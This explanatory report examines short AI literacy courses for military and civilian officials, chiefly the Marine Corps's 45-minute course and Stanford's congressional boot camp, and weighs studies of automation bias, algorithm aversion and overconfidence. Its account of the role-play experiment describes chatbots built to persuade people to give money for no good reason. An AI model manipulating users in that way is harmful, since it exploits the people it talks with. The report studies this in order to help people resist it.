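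The course therefore seems to be mostly about using tools, with some understanding added. Its 45 minutes, split evenly among the nine subjects Congress listed in 2019, would allow five minutes for each. That may be enough to warn someone that a chatbot invents facts, but working through the contract example or the arithmetic of airport screening would take up most of the course. Some evidence also suggests that people with a little knowledge of AI rely on it too much, in which case a short course could do harm.

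The Corps plans to follow the 45-minute basic course with intermediate and advanced courses in the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026. It presents the basic course as a way to surround better-trained Marines with informed colleagues, which is a reasonable aim and takes little time. A bigger weakness than the course's length is that Marines only have to take it once, when the models they use may change every few months. RAND Corporation researchers have proposed a more durable approach for the Air Force, with "stackable" certificates that people would collect over their careers, according to Stassis (2026), in *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields*.

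The rest of the department is also moving towards compulsory basics. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515* (AGORA, 2025) requires it to add the security problems AI creates to its mandatory cybersecurity training by 18 December 2026. The requirement covers only one kind of failure, but it applies to civilian employees as well as the armed forces. In November, Vincent (2026) reported in *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training* that the department now calls AI a "fundamental requirement" of training for cybersecurity staff.

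In December, Rebecca Morgan, who directs the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's academy, said the Pentagon was creating AI training that would be "very basic" but required (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel*). The Pentagon had published a strategy for its whole workforce more than six years earlier.

### Courses for congressional staff and civil servants

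Most officials who make national security policy are civilians, and section 256 was not written for them. Horowitz and Kahn raised this problem in January 2020. For senior leaders, they proposed wargames, examples of successful and failed AI projects, training in the risks of automation bias (relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants), and "coding 101". They also recommended executive courses at universities such as Stanford. In the longer term, they wanted better science teaching in schools and earlier promotion for policy staff who know about AI.

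They didn't explain how much coding leaders should do or what they would gain from it. The contract case suggests that a short exercise in training and testing a model would be more useful than general programming lessons, which could easily leave out test data. Their proposal on automation bias looks stronger, because it concerns a mistake that senior leaders themselves might make.

Horowitz and Kahn also wanted to expand a programme in which Buchanan and CSET taught congressional staff about AI, but they didn't give its length or syllabus. Much more is public about the annual boot camp for congressional staff run by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Stanford HAI's schedule, *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists 15 sessions over three days in August 2026, about 15 and a half hours in all, not counting visits and dinners.

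The first day nearly covers Buchanan's triad, with an hour on data and an hour on chips, followed by sessions on safety and governance. Later sessions cover health care, robotics, schools, energy, law and agents, with 90 minutes on national security. The course is a broad survey, and no session is devoted to coding. A staffer would probably leave with better questions about training data, but might not have had time to practise asking them about a real bill or contract.

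The boot camp is also small. LegiStorm's *Stanford's AI boot camp continues to welcome congressional staffers* reports 24 participants in 2022, 32 in 2023 and 27 in 2024, a total of 83, while Congress employs thousands. The organisers have modest ambitions for each participant. VentureBeat's *The Stanford University boot camp teaching Congress about AI* quotes a remark about an earlier Stanford boot camp on cybersecurity, that taking someone "from a three to a five" out of ten would be a service to the nation.

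The Foundation for American Innovation runs an AI policy fellowship for conservative staff. Transformer describes it as training for mid-career people from Congress and the administration, but doesn't give its length or syllabus. The foundation also co-sponsors a network for more senior policymakers, with dinners, expert sessions and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Supporters of such programmes want staff to know which questions to ask and which answers to distrust.

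These programmes are more independent than a company briefing, though not completely. The main dinner at Stanford's 2026 boot camp featured Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and the closing speakers included John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company. Staff can learn a lot from such people and may get to question them, but they need to have learned something from someone else first.

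British officials have reached similar conclusions about depth. *Civil servants need AI confidence, not just coding skills, say government leaders* (Horton, 2026) covers a panel discussion held in April 2026. Gemma Elsworth of the Department for Work and Pensions told the panel that everyone from data-entry staff to the most senior leader needed a broad understanding of AI, but only technology and data teams needed more depth. Claudia Lundie of the Home Office wanted leaders to become "effective owners" of AI systems, not technical experts. Neither department is a defence ministry, and the speakers offered experience and opinion, not measurements.

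They did make two practical suggestions. Lundie said the Home Office had taught staff about governance, ethics and safety before the tools, whereas the Marine course covers concepts and tools in the same 45 minutes. She also complained that commercial courses use examples from sales and marketing, which mean little to civil servants. The 2020 American strategy planned to take all its teaching material from industry, except on subjects unique to defence. That would keep the technical content up to date, but a border official would probably learn more from the airport screening example than from one about predicting which customers will buy.

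## Whether more knowledge leads to better decisions

A course can raise people's test scores without changing how they respond to advice from software. They can rely on the advice too much (automation bias), or reject it in favour of their own judgment when the advice is better (algorithm aversion). Training that reduces one of these errors may increase the other. An official who learned to distrust every output would never follow a bad recommendation, but would also ignore the good ones.

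Automation bias takes two forms. A border officer makes an error of commission by detaining a harmless traveller because the software flagged him, and an error of omission by letting a suspicious traveller through because no flag appeared.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) give a military example of algorithm aversion in *What is Human in Judgment*. By their account, the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and shot the plane down. They also cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Long experience with an accurate system may therefore make its users less careful.

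### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn, who called for AI literacy in 2020, later ran an experiment relevant to that argument. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal publication 2024) describes a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States.

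Participants had to identify whether an aeroplane belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten timed rounds. In each, they had 7 or 10 seconds to look at an aircraft with some features hidden, and gave an answer. They then usually received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was correct, and it was wrong about half the time.

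Each participant also got a score for "AI background". Two-fifths of it measured familiarity, meaning how much someone had heard or read about AI, and two-fifths measured experience, meaning programming and the use of applications that the person recognised as AI. Only the remaining fifth measured knowledge, using two quiz questions that just 25 people answered entirely correctly. One question asked what types of AI there are, and someone could give the right answer (supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning) and still be misled by a vendor's claim that a system is "98% accurate".

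The main result was the chance that a participant would change an answer after advice from an AI, with other characteristics held at their averages:

| Measure | At the lowest score | At the peak | At the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Combined AI background | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn had predicted this pattern. They think people with no background are wary of AI, while beginners believe they understand it but don't know enough to notice its limits. Psychologists call this kind of overconfidence the Dunning-Kruger effect.

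It is less clear what level of background makes people most likely to follow the AI. The simple averages peak near the typical score of about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Based on its published coefficients, the statistical model behind the table's last row peaks at about 0.42. Three-quarters of participants scored below roughly 0.31, so if the model is right, most people would become more likely to follow the AI as they learned more. The model's 16 percent also seems to apply to a perfect score of 1, which nobody achieved. At the highest actual score, about 0.9, the same formula gives 18 or 19 percent, close to the figure for people with no background. The fall at the upper end is also based on few people's answers, unlike the rise at the lower end, which is based on many.

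Changing an answer can also be reasonable. Someone who identifies 60 percent of aircraft correctly should normally defer to a system that gets 80 percent right, but not to one that gets 50 percent right. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than guessing. Many of them therefore had little to lose by taking advice, especially from a source said to have "undergone extensive testing and training".

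The best evidence on the quality of decisions comes from participants who did badly in the practice rounds. When those with little AI background changed their answers after AI advice, about half of the changes were from wrong to right. Among those with the most background, the share was nearly 70 percent. This is modest support for AI literacy, though the measure leaves out cases where people ignored good advice.

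### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They counted mistakes only in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Young members of the public |
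|---|---|---|
| Average AI background score | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% of trials | 9.0% of trials |
| Rejected correct AI advice | 44.4% of trials | 45.1% of trials |

The figures for wrong advice look small because they include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the adjusted chance of following it was 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

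The figures for correct advice are harder to interpret. The 702 members of the public played 3,510 easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so about 1,560 of those rounds should have included it. Kahn and colleagues counted 1,592. They therefore seem to have included rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. If so, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly and kept that answer when the AI agreed would count as having rejected correct advice. The near-identical 44.4 and 45.1 percent would then be a poor measure of how averse either group was to AI advice.

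The cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did, but training may not be the reason. *Defense One* concluded from this result that training works, under the headline *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026). But nobody assigned people at random to West Point or to a course on AI, and the two groups differed in many other ways. The cadets were at an American military academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. About 72 percent of the cadets were men, against 43 percent of the public. The cadets had also chosen to take part, for a tiny amount of course credit, and just under half of those invited finished the survey.

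They were already better at the task before they got any advice, and people who can identify an aeroplane themselves have less reason to listen to a computer. ChatGPT also came out between the two surveys. Kahn and colleagues reply that the three-year gap shouldn't matter because recognising aeroplanes doesn't depend on knowledge of technology. That is fair for the recognition part of the task, but people's readiness to accept an AI's advice could well have changed in those years.

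Kahn and colleagues used a regression to adjust for some of these differences, including practice scores, sex, age, trust in AI and AI background. Cadets still had about 61 percent lower odds of following wrong advice. AI background had no detectable effect, so the cadets' higher scores for it don't explain the result. The cause might be military training in careful decisions, the sort of person West Point admits, or the cadets' knowledge that they may one day use such systems in combat.

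The cadet study's regression tested for a straight-line relationship, so it could have missed a pattern in which errors rise and then fall as people learn more. The result therefore doesn't refute the earlier curve, but it also isn't evidence that AI literacy made anyone more careful. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove training was the cause.

More encouragingly, the cadets paid attention to testing. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. The young members of the public barely distinguished between the two. Supporters of AI literacy want officials to get into the habit of asking how well a system has been tested. Most soldiers may not have this habit, since Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the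 average military right now".

### Willingness and overconfidence

Most people expect those who know more about AI to be more eager to use it. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) report four surveys in which 64 to 74 percent of respondents predicted this. They also asked 36 senior executives at a European insurance company, all of whom said they would aim new AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

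Tully and colleagues' own studies mostly found the opposite, that people who knew less about AI were keener to use it. In one, 234 students took a 25-question test on AI and then rated, on a five-point scale, how far they would let a chatbot write their assignments. Students who got ten more answers right gave ratings about half a point lower on average. People who knew less were more likely to find AI magical, which seems to have made them keener to use it, even though they also thought it less capable and feared it more. Tully and colleagues suggest that companies might benefit from marketing AI to people who know less about it, which officials who buy AI might want to bear in mind.

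The pattern reversed for tasks that people don't think of as needing human qualities such as humour or emotion. Matching wing shapes is arguably such a task, unlike advising on how a foreign leader will react, so knowledge might make an analyst more willing to use software for the first and warier of using it for the second. That would be sensible, but these studies measured people's willingness to use AI, not their ability to catch its mistakes.

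Researchers have also tested whether people know how well they are doing when they use AI. Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, had 246 Americans use ChatGPT to answer 20 logic questions from the law school admission test. They scored about 13 on average, roughly three points more than people who had taken the test without AI, but thought they had scored about 17. Most trusted the chatbot heavily, often pasting in the question and accepting the answer. In a second study, 452 people still overestimated their scores when offered a bonus for estimating them accurately, according to Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*.

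People with more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores by more, and this finding attracted the most attention. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes AI-literate users as the most overconfident. The correlation in the first study was only 0.21, so technical understanding accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in overestimates. Overestimating had no clear link with people's rated ability to appraise AI critically, which is closer to what AI literacy means for officials.

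Participants also rated their own understanding. Someone who overrates their test score may also overrate their knowledge of AI, and that alone could produce a small correlation. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a mismatch between self-ratings and objective tests. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), an evaluation of a school workshop, students' self-ratings did not predict how well they handled a chatbot or did the task. The workshop changed what students did with the chatbot more clearly than what they reported about themselves. Asking participants how confident they feel could easily mislead a department about whether its AI courses work.

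Overconfidence can lead people to rely on AI too little as well as too much. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) found that people who overestimated their own performance relied less on an AI system and did worse than people who judged themselves accurately. An overconfident official might accept a chatbot's answer without checking it, or dismiss a correct warning from a targeting system.

### Playing the part of a language model

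Most of this research compares people who already differ. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) instead randomly assigned 274 American adults to one of two short lessons. One group watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI. The other spent about 15 minutes playing a language model in training, first choosing the most likely next word, then imitating sample answers, and finally picking the better of two acceptable replies. Wrong choices raised an error score on the screen, much as errors do in real training.

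Everyone then talked with a chatbot that tried to persuade them to give to a children's charity, hand over money for no good reason, or choose a particular hotel. The role-play group had 42 percent lower odds of being persuaded. At that reduction, if half of an untrained group gave in, about 37 percent of a trained group would. The true reduction in odds could plausibly be from 4 to 65 percent.

This is the best evidence here that a short lesson on how models work can change behaviour. But the lesson may have made people more suspicious in general, since resistance rose against the charity and the hotel as well as the dubious request for money. Self-rated AI literacy went up, but the increase didn't explain the effect. The lesson also included examples of stereotyping and manipulation, so the material on how models are trained may not have caused the effect. No real money changed hands, and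 Fan and colleagues tested people immediately afterwards, so it is unknown how long the effect lasts.

### The missing trial with officials

The ideal study would randomly assign some officials to a course on machine learning, wait a few months, and test whether they made better decisions than the others, either about AI or when using it. A brief search in December 2026 found no such trial, although it could have missed one.

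Some studies come close to testing whether AI training improves officials' decisions. *Debiasing Policymakers* (2024) reports a randomised experiment on how a course affected policymakers' decisions. It shows that such trials are possible, but the course taught behavioural economics. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists register trials, lists one in Sri Lanka that randomly splits about 60 officials into two groups. About 30 volunteers outside that randomised comparison will get an AI platform with complementary training. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) covers a Brazilian course for public servants that included four hours on AI. It reports gains in productivity, but a caseworker can process more cases without making better decisions.

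Officials may also learn from scandals. In *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) tested 1,345 civil servants shortly after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm used in childcare benefits. Members of the public in earlier tests had accepted advice more readily when it matched a stereotype, but the civil servants did not. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to biased algorithms. This is plausible, but the study had no comparison group of civil servants who hadn't heard of the scandal.

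### What a very short course might do

The aircraft curve is a reason to worry about courses as short as the Marine Corps's 45-minute one. A beginner who hears what AI can do and then has a successful first session with a chatbot gains familiarity and experience, which together make up four-fifths of the background score. That could move them towards the peak, where people follow AI advice most readily. But this is a guess, because the curve is based on different people at one moment rather than the same people over a course.

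In the role-play experiment, a 15-minute lesson on how models produce convincing text made people harder to persuade, which suggests that a lesson's content may matter more than its length. Examples of failure therefore look like a safer use of a very short course than practice with the tools, though they could still do harm if users start refusing good advice.

The Marine Corps is well placed to test whether the course improves decisions. It could randomly assign some Marines to do a short exercise before the course and others to do it a month after. The exercise would include both right and wrong AI advice, and the Marine Corps would count how often Marines followed wrong advice and how often they rejected right advice. If untrained Marines followed wrong advice 18 percent of the time, a test with about 550 Marines in each group, each given one piece of wrong advice, would have an 80 percent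 chance of detecting a fall to 12 percent.
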